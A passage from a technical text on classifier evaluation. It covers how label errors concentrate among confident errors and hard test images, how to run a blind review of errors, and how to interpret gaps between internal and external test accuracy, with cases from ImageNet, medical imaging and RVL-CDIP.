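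Scores from different classifiers are also hard to compare. One may give 0.99 to half of all items while another rarely goes above 0.8, even if both rank the items equally well.

The most confident errors are best listed separately for each condition and each classifier. An analyst who needs a common scale can replace each score with its rank within its condition. For a false positive, a useful rank is the share of violating messages in that condition that score lower. A harmless message that outscores 95 percent of the violating ones is an extreme error, whether its score is 0.97 or 0.60.

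### What the list leaves out

Suppose that six of the ten most confident false positives quote song lyrics. If only 12 of the 800 harmless messages quote lyrics, the filter flags at least half of such messages, compared with 5 percent of harmless messages overall. But if 480 of the 800 do, six in ten is the proportion to expect by chance. The list doesn't show how many harmless messages quote lyrics, so the analyst has to count them before drawing any conclusion.

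The list also doesn't represent the other errors, most of which may lie just past the threshold and have little in common with the extreme ones. Estimating the share of all errors that come from wrong labels therefore requires a random sample. If a larger test produced 4,000 false positives and the analyst found 18 label errors in a random 100 of them, the analyst would estimate that about 18 percent of the 4,000 were label errors, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 27 percent.

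The top of the list is still the better place to look for faults that a single example can reveal, such as a wrong label, a bug in the text preprocessing, or a kind of message nobody had thought of. A random sample of the same size would often miss a rare fault.

### Why label errors rise to the top

Suppose 8 of the 800 messages labelled harmless actually break the rules. A good filter scores them like other violating messages, so most get high scores and count as false positives.

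Assume that 70 percent of violating messages score above 0.9, but only 0.5 percent of harmless ones. Then 5.6 of the 8 mislabelled messages and 4.0 of the 792 truly harmless ones should score that high. At the threshold of 0.5, the filter catches 90 percent of violating messages, or 7.2 of the 8. The 40 false positives then divide as follows (the fractions are expected numbers):

| Score | Label errors | Real false positives | Share that are label errors |
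|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 59% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.6 | 28.8 | 5% |
| All false positives | 7.2 | 32.8 | 18% |

Only 1 percent of the labels are wrong, but they account for 18 percent of the false positives and more than half of those scoring above 0.9. There is one violating message mislabelled as harmless for every 99 that are harmless. A violating message is 140 times as likely as a harmless one to score above 0.9 (70 percent against 0.5 percent), so the odds that a false positive above 0.9 is mislabelled are 140 to 99, or about 1.4 to 1.

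Improving the filter makes the list a worse guide to its real mistakes. If a new version gave only 0.25 percent of harmless messages a score above 0.9, label errors would make up 74 percent of the false positives in that range. But annotators may have mislabelled these eight messages because the violations were subtle, and the filter may give them lower scores for the same reason. If only 40 percent of them scored above 0.9, the share for the current version would be 45 percent instead of 59.

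Label errors distort the results more for the smaller class. If 8 of the 200 messages labelled violating were really harmless, the filter would correctly let through about 7.6 of them, and those would make up 38 percent of its 20 recorded misses.

An analyst can combine readings from the top of the list and from the rest only by weighting each group by its size. In a test set a hundred times as large, the filter would make about 956 false positives scored above 0.9 and 3,044 below. Reading 100 from each group might turn up 59 label errors in the first and 5 in the second. Pooling the two samples gives 64 of 200, or 32 percent. The correct weighted figure is (0.59 × 956 + 0.05 × 3,044)/4,000, or 18 percent.

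*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form of this weighting, in which each checked item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The method uses earlier results to decide which group of labels to sample next. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, it needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points. A simple random sample with the usual approximate interval would have needed 1,481 checks, even if the true variance were known in advance.

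Lin and colleagues also show why it matters which species is mistaken for which. A biodiversity index was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Labeling cattle as lions can add a rare species to the site's species list, while confusing two common species hardly changes the index.

### Wrong labels among the hardest images

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how concentrated label errors are among the images that classifiers get wrong. Developers often make image tests harder by keeping only the images that current models misclassify. Guo calls this rule a failure screen and the images it keeps survivors.

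The experiment used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. For ReImageNet, the newer relabelling, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object. Guo counts an original label as wrong if its class is not among the boxed objects. For the older one, ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed. Guo ran 103 public classifiers on the images and fitted the main results on 66 of them, all trained with ImageNet labels. By ReImageNet, the share of wrong labels rises steeply as the screen becomes stricter:

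| Images kept | Number | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| One standard classifier (ResNet-50) is wrong | about 12,000 | 28% |
| At least 50 of the 66 classifiers are wrong | 5,735 | 42% |
| All 66 classifiers are wrong | 1,892 | 61% |

(The percentages leave out the few images whose annotators were unsure.) According to ReaL, 15.7 percent of all labels are wrong, compared with 69 percent of labels on the images that all 66 classifiers miss. But the two relabellings often disagree about individual images, and fewer than a third of the images that at least one counts as mislabelled are counted as mislabelled by both. The evidence that wrong labels are more common among the images every classifier misses is therefore stronger than the evidence about whether any particular image is mislabelled.

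Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label, because a failure screen is not quite the same as a list of confident errors. Guo took as many of the lowest-ranked images as the strictest screen had selected, and 58 percent of them had wrong labels. The two groups had 77 percent of their images in common.

Another 26 percent of the images that passed the strictest screen were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects, so a classifier could name an object in the picture and still be marked wrong. Only 11 percent were the kind of image the screen's designers would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that none of the classifiers named.

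### The formula, and where it predicts badly

Guo relates the share of wrong labels among survivors, θ, to three other quantities:

θ = πc/f,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the share of mislabelled items that survive, and f is the share of all items that survive. The formula follows from counting. Of N items, πcN are mislabelled survivors and fN are survivors of any kind, and θ is the first number divided by the second. For the filter's false positives above 0.9, π is 1 percent, c is 70 percent and f is 1.2 percent, which again gives 59 percent.

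On ImageNet, about 21 percent of the mislabelled images survive the strictest screen, compared with 1.6 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Guo found that the share of wrong labels among the survivors rises fairly regularly as fewer images survive. Each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.34 if the screen is tightened by adding classifiers, and 1.49 if it is tightened by adding differently cropped views of each image. The second figure supports the suspicion about persistent errors, since an image that fails in more views is more likely to be mislabelled.

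A curve fitted to these results predicted the share of wrong labels for two other families of classifiers to within 2.4 percentage points on average, but those classifiers were tested on the same images. The curve was less accurate on ImageNet-V2, a newer set collected in the same way, where it predicted that 46 percent of the images missed by all 66 classifiers would have wrong labels and 67 percent did. Even on CIFAR-10, where only 0.8 percent of labels are wrong, one of the strictest screens left 13 images, 7 of them mislabelled.

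The clearest exception in the other direction is ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong when they could choose among only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When Guo applied a similar rule to validation images from those classes, it kept 2.3 percent of them. Of the images kept, 24.1 percent had wrong labels, whereas the curve had predicted 60.4 percent.

The restricted choice of answers explains most of the difference. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9 percent of the images survived and 28 percent of those had wrong labels, within 4 points of the prediction. Removing 800 classes prevents many mistakes on correctly and wrongly labelled images alike. The share of mislabelled images that survived fell from about 30 percent to 8.5 percent, nearly in proportion to the share of all images that survived, so θ, which depends on the ratio c/f, hardly changed. A short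 list of errors therefore contains many label errors only if whatever shortened it removed a larger share of the real errors than of the label errors.

People also hand-picked clear images for the published ImageNet-A. A volunteer who checked 200 of them for Guo could decide on 140 and judged 10 percent of those labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Human checking probably also helped with AdVQA, a set of picture questions that had fooled models, which excludes questions people judged unanswerable. Annotators disagreed widely about the answers to 10.5 percent of the remaining questions, compared with 19.2 percent in a set not selected for difficulty.

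### Correction changes scores more than rankings

Guo then examined how correcting the labels changes models' results on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that one model could not classify in any of 324 zoomed views. About half of the images come from ImageNet, and for 32 percent of those, none of the labels that the test accepts is correct.

Adding the missing correct answers raised the best model's accuracy on this half from 62.5 to 70.5 percent, but that scoring still counts the original wrong labels as correct. When Guo accepted only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture, and left out pictures with no ImageNet class, accuracy went from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, a change that could be noise. Under this scoring, 26 percent of the model's previous errors became correct, and 13 percent of its previous successes became errors because they had matched labels for objects that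 weren't there. The two changes nearly cancelled out because the model had more successes than errors to begin with.

Rankings changed little under any version. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.90 and 0.95 for the 103 models. Under the strict scoring it was 0.93, so about 3.5 percent of model pairs changed order, and no model in the top ten moved more than two places. A developer may not need corrected labels to tell which of two models is better, unless the models are close. But anyone reading the errors to find out what is wrong with a model needs them, because 51 percent of the best model's original errors on this half of the test were on images without a correct accepted answer.

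As models improve, a larger share of their mistakes also fall on wrongly labeled images. On ImageNet, that share ranged from 18 percent for AlexNet, the 2012 network, to 42 percent for the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

### Earlier searches for label errors

Researchers were using the same tendency to find wrong labels well before this. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that uses predictions for items the model did not train on. It sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class on items with that label. In the message filter, a message labelled harmless becomes a suspect if its score is at least as high as the average score of messages labelled violating. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be overconfident about one class, and that class would supply too many of the suspects under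 a shared threshold.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known test sets and showed each suspected error to five crowd workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the suspected errors, which implied that at least 3.3 percent of the labels in these sets were wrong. For ImageNet, the error rate was about 6 percent.

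That was a lower bound, because nobody had checked the labels that the method did not flag. Experts then reviewed samples of flagged and unflagged ImageNet images and found label errors in 41.4 percent of the flagged images and 16 percent of the others. Since 89 percent of the images were unflagged, they contained about three quarters of the label errors, and the overall rate was closer to 20 percent than to 6. More than half of the errors among unflagged images were pictures that showed both the recorded class and another likely one, which Guo counts as correctly labelled. If such pictures are not counted as errors, the experts' figures imply an overall rate of about 9 percent, close to the 11.1 percent from ReImageNet.

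### When the classifier has learned the mistakes

A mislabelled image can appear in a list of errors only if the classifier disagrees with its label. Among Guo's classifiers, a typical model disagreed with the label on 53 percent of the mislabelled images. On the rest, its answer matched the wrong label, so the test counted it as correct.

The problem is worst when the label errors follow a pattern. Suppose the site's annotators regularly marked threats phrased as jokes as harmless, in both the training data and the test set. The filter learns to do the same. If the test set contains 30 such messages labelled harmless, they might all score about 0.05 and count as correct decisions. If one careful annotator labelled two others as violating, those two would top the list of missed violations. The analyst would then find two correct labels that look suspicious and none of the 30 wrong ones.

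Confident learning has the same weakness because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true class. Consistently mislabelling one kind of threat breaks that assumption. On a set of scanned documents with systematic label errors, Larson and Leach found that the method flagged only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the wrong labels. It flagged the fewest when used with their most accurate model.

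The 2021 audit offers some further evidence that accurate models learn such patterns. On the ImageNet images whose labels the crowd workers had corrected, NASNet ranked first of 34 models by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 moved from last to first. But part of this reversal may come from how the images were chosen. ResNet-50 had suggested a different label for each image and the workers had agreed, which favours models that behave like ResNet-50. ResNet-50 itself ranked second by the corrected labels.

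To find systematic label errors, an analyst has to read items that the classifier got right. The simplest way is to read a random sample of them. If the analyst suspects that a particular kind of message is mislabeled, it is more efficient to search for that kind and check all the labels, regardless of the filter's output.

### When the label and the input tell different stories

An audit of aircraft repairs shows that some disagreements are neither label errors nor classifier errors. Ihshaish and colleagues worked with records from GE Aerospace, which repairs cockpit displays. A technician writes a report after diagnosing a fault, and a separate record lists the parts that the shop then uses. The researchers trained a classifier to predict from the report which assemblies would be replaced, and took the correct answers from the parts record. Maintenance engineers then reviewed all 168 errors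 in a test set of 1,279 repairs:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The report and the parts record disagree | 126 (75%) | The report describes a faulty processor card and a damaged key panel. The classifier predicts that both were replaced, but the parts record lists only the key panel. |
| Classifier error | 35 (21%) | The report describes a failed key panel, which the shop replaced. The classifier predicts no replacement. |
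| No class fits the fault | 7 (4%) | The unit needs a power-supply card, which is not one of the possible answers. |

In 61 of the 126 disagreements, the report described a faulty part but the shop issued no such part. The parts record may still be right about what was replaced. If the purpose is to forecast demand for spare parts, the label is correct and the report doesn't contain enough information to predict it. If the purpose is to identify faults, the classifier's answer may be better. Reviewers need to know what the label is supposed to mean before they can call it wrong.

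The 75 percent figure is probably less reliable than it looks. The reviewers saw the report, the recorded answer and the prediction together, which may have made them more likely to agree with the classifier. Ihshaish and colleagues recorded no measure of agreement between reviewers. Nobody reviewed the correct predictions, so it is unknown what share of them have the same kind of conflict.

### Judging the errors blind

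A blind review avoids most of these problems. The reviewer reads each item without knowing the classifier's prediction, its score or which list the item came from. If the filter has only two classes, the analyst can easily hide the recorded label too and ask the reviewer to decide from the text and the site's written rules. The analyst then compares the answers with the recorded labels.

Suggested answers can influence people even when they aren't told the source. In the 2021 audit, crowd workers chose between the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. They spent about 5 seconds on each image and accepted the suggestion for 24.7 percent of the flagged images. Experts spent 67 seconds on each image and looked up unfamiliar classes. They accepted the suggestion for 17.7 percent of the same images and more often decided that neither label was right.

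If the review includes only the filter's errors, the reviewer can guess that something is wrong with each one. Corrections can also only raise the filter's accuracy, because nobody looks for decisions that were counted as correct only because the label was wrong. For the clean condition, a reasonable set would be all 60 errors and 60 randomly chosen correct decisions, in shuffled order. Any overall estimate needs to weight the 60 correct decisions separately, since they represent 940 messages.

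Guo's check of ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Hard adds two safeguards, repeated images and control images with known correct labels. A volunteer saw 400 images from the two tests, mixed with 20 repeats and 30 controls. Half of the controls were shown with wrong labels. The volunteer's answers agreed on all 12 repeats that received a definite verdict both times. On the controls, the volunteer never called a correct label wrong but accepted 4 of 14 wrong ones.

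The controls make it possible to correct the result. Let w be the share of correct labels that the reviewer calls wrong, and m the share of wrong labels that the reviewer accepts. If the reviewer calls a share q of all labels wrong, the estimated true share is

(q − w) / (1 − w − m).

The volunteer judged 41 percent of the labels wrong in the part of ImageNet-Hard that doesn't come from ImageNet. With w = 0 and m = 4/14, the corrected estimate is 0.41/0.714, or 57 percent. The interval is wide, from 40 to 90 percent, mainly because 14 controls with wrong labels are too few to measure m well.

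Reviewers also need the option to answer "unclear". Guo's volunteer chose this for 60 of the 200 images from ImageNet-A. Counting all 60 labels as correct puts the share of wrong labels at 7 percent, and counting them all as wrong puts it at 37 percent. This range is much wider than the interval for the decided images. A second reviewer can settle some of these cases. In the 2021 expert review of ImageNet, at least two people judged each image separately. They agreed on 77 percent, and the group discussed the rest until it reached a decision.

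Language models can do some of this work, but their reliability varies with the material. Guo used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that failure screens had selected, 86 percent of the labels both models rejected were wrong, and the models found 68 percent of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only 1 of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had identified. Anyone who uses such judges should first test them on similar items that people have already reviewed.

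After the review, the analyst can recompute the error rates with the corrected labels and publish them next to the original rates, as Guo recommends. A correction to a clean message's label normally applies to the message's whole row in the item-by-condition table. Truncated messages are an exception, because the reviewer has to judge the text the filter received.

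## The gap between internal and external test data

A classifier can do worse on items from a different source, even unaltered ones. The data gap measures this loss, but it is harder to interpret than a drop between conditions because the items are new and people may have selected and labelled them differently.

### Differences, ratios and gaps between gaps

Suppose a second discussion site is thinking of using the invented message filter. It labels 1,000 of its own messages, again 200 violating and 800 harmless, and makes the same altered versions of them. The results, also invented, are:

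| Condition | Internal accuracy | External accuracy | Gap (points) | Gap minus clean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.0% | 89.0% | 5.0 | |
| Typos | 91.8% | 85.3% | 6.5 | +1.5 |
| Paraphrased | 89.2% | 84.5% | 4.7 | −0.3 |
| Truncated | 90.4% | 82.0% | 8.4 | +3.4 |

If Iₖ is internal accuracy in condition k and Eₖ is external accuracy, the gap in that condition is

Gₖ = Iₖ − Eₖ.

On clean messages, the filter's accuracy is 94.0 percent on internal data and 89.0 percent on external data, a gap of 5.0 points. The filter keeps 95 percent of its internal accuracy (89.0/94.0), but its error rate is 1.8 times as high (11.0/6.0).

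The last column is a difference of gaps, where G₀ is the clean gap:

Gₖ − G₀ = (E₀ − Eₖ) − (I₀ − Iₖ).

The right-hand side is the external degradation minus the internal degradation. Truncation lowers the score by 7.0 points on the second site's messages and by 3.6 on the first's. Perhaps the second site's messages are longer, so truncation removes more text. Paraphrase lowers the score by about the same amount at both sites.

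The gap is noisy because the two sets of messages are unpaired. The variances of the two accuracies add, so the clean gap has a standard error of 1.2 points and a 95 percent interval of 2.6 to 7.4. The difference between the degraded and clean gaps benefits from pairing, since each degraded message is compared with its clean version. If truncation changes the result for a tenth of the messages at each site, the standard error of this difference is about 1.4 points. The 3.4-point difference for truncation is then probably real, while the −0.3 for paraphrase could easily be chance.

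Accuracy can also show a gap when the filter works equally well at both sites. Suppose its error rates on clean messages were the same at both sites, 10 percent for misses and 5 percent for false alarms, but half of those at the second site broke the rules. Accuracy there would be 92.5 percent, a gap of 1.5 points, while balanced accuracy would show no gap.

### Where the internal data end

The gap can appear even within a single dataset, depending on how the developer splits it. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, studied classifiers that diagnose faults in neural network training runs from their logs. The 5,542 logs came from only 38 programs, into which Jahan had inserted many different faults. Balanced accuracy on four types of fault was 0.469 when Jahan split the logs without regard to program, so that the same programs appeared in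 training and testing, but 0.279 when Jahan held out whole programs.

The gap between internal and external scores is 0.190, with an interval of 0.053 to 0.258. The classifier keeps about 60 percent of its internal score on unseen programs. But guessing would score 0.25, so the classifier loses 87 percent of its performance above that baseline, and the interval for its score on unseen programs, 0.232 to 0.319, includes the score from guessing. Jahan traced the gap to features that differ between programs, which a classifier can learn instead of the signs of a fault. The internal score is the right one for someone who will only diagnose new runs of the same 38 programs.

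### Two external failures in medicine

Medical researchers call a test on internal data internal validation and one on external data external validation. Two external validations are especially well known.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from these two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would give an AUC of 0.861 without any information about the patient's lungs. The researchers also showed that a network could tell the hospital systems apart almost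 perfectly. Recognising the hospital would therefore raise a network's AUC on the internal test, but it would not help with patients from Indiana.

The second case is a sepsis alarm that Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, had sold to hundreds of hospitals. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the alarm missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it went off in 18 percent of all stays. The gap of 0.13 to 0.20 may not come entirely from the new patients, since Epic and the researchers may have defined sepsis differently, but the missed cases and false alarms are a problem for the Michigan hospital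 either way.

### When the labels follow different rules

Differences in labelling alone can produce most of a gap. Public databases give each known software vulnerability a CVE number and a CWE category for its type of weakness. In *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification*, Mosievskiy (2026) trained a small language model to pick one of 205 categories from a written description of the vulnerability. The model was right on 87.4 percent of the internal test set and 75.6 percent of 1,000 vulnerabilities in CTI-Bench, an external test. The gap is 11.8 points, although the training data included other vulnerabilities from the same years.

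One difference is how specific the labels are. Mosievskiy relabeled the training descriptions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to choose narrow categories, such as heap buffer overflow. CTI-Bench uses the labels of the US National Vulnerability Database, which are often broader. On the vulnerabilities that CTI-Bench labels "out-of-bounds write", the classifier was right only 24.2 percent of the time, mostly because it named a narrower type. Also counting a category's direct parents and children as correct removed 109 of the classifier's 244 external errors and raised its accuracy to 86.5 percent.

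Mosievskiy says that counting near misses as correct closes nearly the entire gap, but this compares an external accuracy of 86.5 percent that includes near misses with an internal accuracy of 87.4 percent that excludes them. If near misses made up the same share of internal errors as of external errors, internal accuracy would rise to about 93 percent, leaving a gap of 6.5 points.

The other difference is that the internal test includes only descriptions on which Sonnet and the database agreed. Among descriptions with both labels, that was 73.1 percent, and they were probably the clearer ones. Suppose the same share of CTI-Bench is equally clear and the model is right on 87.4 percent of it. To reach 75.6 percent overall, it would need to be right on

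(0.756 − 0.731 × 0.874) / 0.269 = 43.5 percent

of the rest. A score that low would be no surprise for a model trained on Sonnet's labels and marked by the database's, so the filter could account for the whole gap by itself. The two explanations overlap, because many of the disagreements are about how specific a category should be, and their effects can't be added together.

In a random sample of 100 cases where Sonnet and the database disagreed, Mosievskiy judged Sonnet's label clearly better in 72 and the database's in 3. This suggests that many of the external "errors" are better than the recorded labels. But Mosievskiy was the only reviewer, is not a specialist in the categories, and read Sonnet's reasoning before deciding.

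### ImageNet-V2: harder pictures by accident

An external test can also be harder than its builders intended. Recht and colleagues collected the 10,000 new photographs in ImageNet-V2 by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, but models score 11 to 14 points lower on them than on the old test set.

For both sets, annotators looked at each picture and decided whether it showed the named class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of annotators who said yes, and pictures with a low frequency tend to be confusing or mislabelled. Recht and colleagues chose their new pictures so that the selection frequencies matched those in ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that this matching was inaccurate because each frequency came from only about ten annotators.

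For example, suppose that 90 percent of people accept a clear picture and 50 percent accept an unclear one. Suppose also that four fifths of ImageNet's pictures are clear, but only one fifth of the new, unfiltered candidates are. Exactly eight of ten annotators will then accept a clear picture 19.4 percent of the time and an unclear one 4.4 percent of the time. Among pictures with eight votes, 95 percent of those from ImageNet are therefore clear, compared with 52 percent of the candidates, even though both groups have the same measured frequency. As with the selection bias of the maximum, choosing items by a noisy measurement favours those whose measurement errors made them more likely to be chosen.

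Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 annotators per picture. The average was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNet-V2, whereas the original measurements had put ImageNet-V2 slightly ahead. For the models they tested, the original drop was 11.7 points. Reweighting the ImageNet-V2 pictures to match ImageNet on the new frequencies reduced it to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise brought it to 4.6, and an explicit model of the noise gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. When they went back to the original annotations and matched pictures using five annotators instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as their explanation predicts.

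So about 8 of the 11.7 points came from how the new pictures were matched. The rest could come from other differences between the sets or from models having adapted to the old test over years of use, and the data are not enough to separate the two.

### RVL-CDIP: several faults in one benchmark

In these two cases, the external test caused at least part of the gap. In RVL-CDIP, the standard test for sorting scanned documents into types, the main problems are in the internal test data. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and fall into 16 categories, such as letters, invoices and résumés. The best published accuracy is 98.8 percent. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers, and 23 of them tested document classification only on RVL-CDIP.

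For the audit, seven annotators spent about two years checking every page. They found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. Half of the mislabeled pages fit none of the categories, about a third belonged in a different one, and the rest fit more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5 percent for pages labeled as résumés to 31.3 percent for pages labeled as letters, many of which were memos. On the 1,166 test pages that the annotators moved to another category, LayoutLMv3, a model that reads text, layout and image together, predicted the original wrong label 75.8 percent of the time.

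At least 35.2 percent of the test pages also have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, including forms that differ only in what somebody filled in. Trained models were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on the pages without a duplicate. To check whether those pages were harder, Larson and Leach used zero-shot image models, which match a page to a category name without training on RVL-CDIP. The accuracy of the zero-shot models hardly changed on the pages without a duplicate.

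The third fault is a shortcut like the one in the pneumonia X-rays. Lawyers had stamped identification codes on about 92 percent of the pages, and documents with neighbouring codes tend to be of the same type. Nearly all the codes on handwritten pages begin with a 5. A classifier given only information about the codes was right 69 percent of the time, against about 6 percent for guessing. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, the accuracy of Donut, a leading model that reads the page image, fell from 95.2 to 84.2 percent.

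Donut's 11-point loss is an extreme case. Seven other image models lost 3.1 to 4.8 points, and the text-only language models BERT and RoBERTa lost 1.4 and 1.8. The seven image models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 9 percent of test pages that fit no category, fit several, or left the annotators unsure, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 on the other pages. On that 9 percent of pages, the models had been using the codes to reproduce labels that the page itself didn't support. When Larson and Leach trained the models on corrected labels, the models lost at most 1.5 points when the codes were erased.

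### RVL-CDIP models on outside documents

Larson and Leach also built an external test set of 1,002 more recent documents, mostly government records and files from the web. The table compares results on it with results on RVL-CDIP's own test pages. In the repaired version, they trained the models on corrected labels and on pages without codes, and tested them on corrected, code-free test pages without duplicates. The external documents stayed the same. All figures are accuracies in percent, and the gaps are in points:

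| Model | Reads | Internal | External | Gap | Internal, repaired | External, repaired | Gap, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image | 89.3 | 61.4 | 27.9 | 90.2 | 70.2 | 20.0 |
| DiT | image | 92.8 | 71.2 | 21.6 | 94.3 | 84.2 | 10.1 |
| Donut (not retrained) | image | 95.2 | 78.9 | 16.3 | 86.0 | 78.9 | 7.1 |
| LayoutLMv3 | text, layout, image | 94.8 | 83.7 | 11.1 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 0.4 |
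| BERT | text | 92.3 | 86.6 | 5.7 | 93.4 | 91.6 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa | text | 92.5 | 88.8 | 3.7 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 0.7 |
| LayoutLM | text, layout | 93.4 | 91.0 | 2.4 | 95.2 | 96.6 | −1.4 |
| SigLIP (zero-shot) | image | 56.2 | 92.3 | −36.1 | 67.1 | 92.3 | −25.2 |

AlexNet has the largest gap and DiT the smallest among the seven image models that Larson and Leach trained. When Donut and another public model are included, image models lose 16.3 to 27.9 points on outside documents. This range matches the 16 to 28 points in the paper's abstract but not the 14 to 28 in its introduction. The introduction also gives a range of 3 to 4 points for text models, which is too narrow because BERT lost 5.7.

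SigLIP's result is the most informative for interpreting these gaps. SigLIP, which wasn't trained on RVL-CDIP, is far more accurate on the outside documents than on RVL-CDIP. The outside documents therefore can't be harder in general, even though the trained image models lost accuracy on them. Larson and Leach included only clear examples in the outside set and found enough for just 12 of the 16 categories. The comparison isn't perfectly neutral, though, because SigLIP learned from web images, which may resemble the outside documents more than they resemble old scans.

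The gap for LayoutLMv3 comes mainly from the handwritten category. With the original labels, the trained versions recognised only 16 to 31 percent of the 176 handwritten pages in the external set, and corrected labels raised this to 93 percent. Handwritten pages make up 18 percent of the external set but only about 6 percent of RVL-CDIP, which widened the gap. An operator who never receives handwriting would have seen a much smaller one.

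Donut's gap shrank from 16.3 to 7.1 points after the repairs, even though its accuracy on outside documents did not change. Only the internal score fell, because codes and duplicates no longer inflated it. A smaller gap can therefore mean that the internal test has become a more accurate measure. For LayoutLMv3, both scores rose.

The repairs raised the internal accuracy of every retrained model by 0.9 to 2.9 points, because correcting the labels added more than removing duplicates and codes took away. However, readers can't correct an old published score by adding up the three separate effects. For these models, the sum is 1.2 to 1.8 points too low, mainly because pages without duplicates have more wrong labels than the others (13.1 percent against 9.4). Removing duplicates therefore appears to lower accuracy more while the labels are still wrong.

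RVL-CDIP also provides images without text, so every developer of a text model has to choose a program to read the pages. Switching between two such programs changed accuracy by 4.1 to 8.3 points. If the internal and external results come from different programs, that alone could produce a gap larger than BERT's.

### Internal and external accuracy across models

A developer would like to know the size of the gap before paying for external labels. One approach relies on how other models have done. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models on pairs of internal and external datasets. They converted each accuracy with z, the function from signal detection theory that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For many pairs the points then lay close to a straight line:

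z(E) = a + b × z(I),

where I and E are one model's internal and external accuracy. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6 percent of the variance among 219 models. For satellite photographs from later years it explained 98.4 percent. Changing a model's design, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line and not away from it.

Such a line lets researchers forecast a new model's external accuracy from its internal accuracy. But fitting the line requires labeling data from the external source and testing a range of models on them, so it can't be used for a source that nobody has tried. A close fit also doesn't explain the gap. The line for ImageNet-V2 fits almost perfectly, even though much of the drop came from noisy matching.

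The line also implies that a model can have a smaller gap simply because its internal accuracy is higher. If a is −0.5 and b is 1, a model with 90 percent internal accuracy would have 78.3 percent external accuracy, and one with 95 percent would have 87.4 percent. The gap is 11.7 points for the first model and 7.6 for the second, although the second is only as robust as its internal accuracy would predict.

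*Effective robustness* corrects for this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines it as external accuracy beyond what the baseline predicts:

ρ = E − β(I),

where β is the line fitted to ordinary models, without any special training for robustness. If a model with 95 percent internal accuracy reaches 90 percent externally, its effective robustness is 90 − 87.4 = 2.6 points.

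A positive value isn't enough to recommend a training method. Suppose a method lowers that baseline model's internal accuracy from 95 to 90 percent and its external accuracy from 87.4 to 82. Its effective robustness is 82 − 78.3 = 3.7 points, but accuracy at the external site has fallen by 5.4 points. The same paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in external accuracy that a method produces. Of the 204 models it covers, only a few improved on both measures, and none by a large amount on both.

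### Exceptions that pooled data conceal

The linear trend between internal and external accuracy doesn't hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found little relationship for Camelyon17, a test in which classifiers look for tumours in tissue images from different hospitals. Among models with 95 percent internal accuracy, external accuracy ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The RVL-CDIP results also depart from the trend when different kinds of model are compared. A simple linear classifier using word counts was right on 88.9 percent of the internal pages and 84.6 percent of the external documents. Donut scored 6.3 points higher than this classifier on the internal pages but 5.7 points lower on the external documents.

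Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that datasets that seem to follow the line can also contain exceptions. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which external items each one got right. They then used a program to search for a subset of items on which the models with higher internal accuracy did worse. On chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from the training data, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 over all the images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77 percent of the total.

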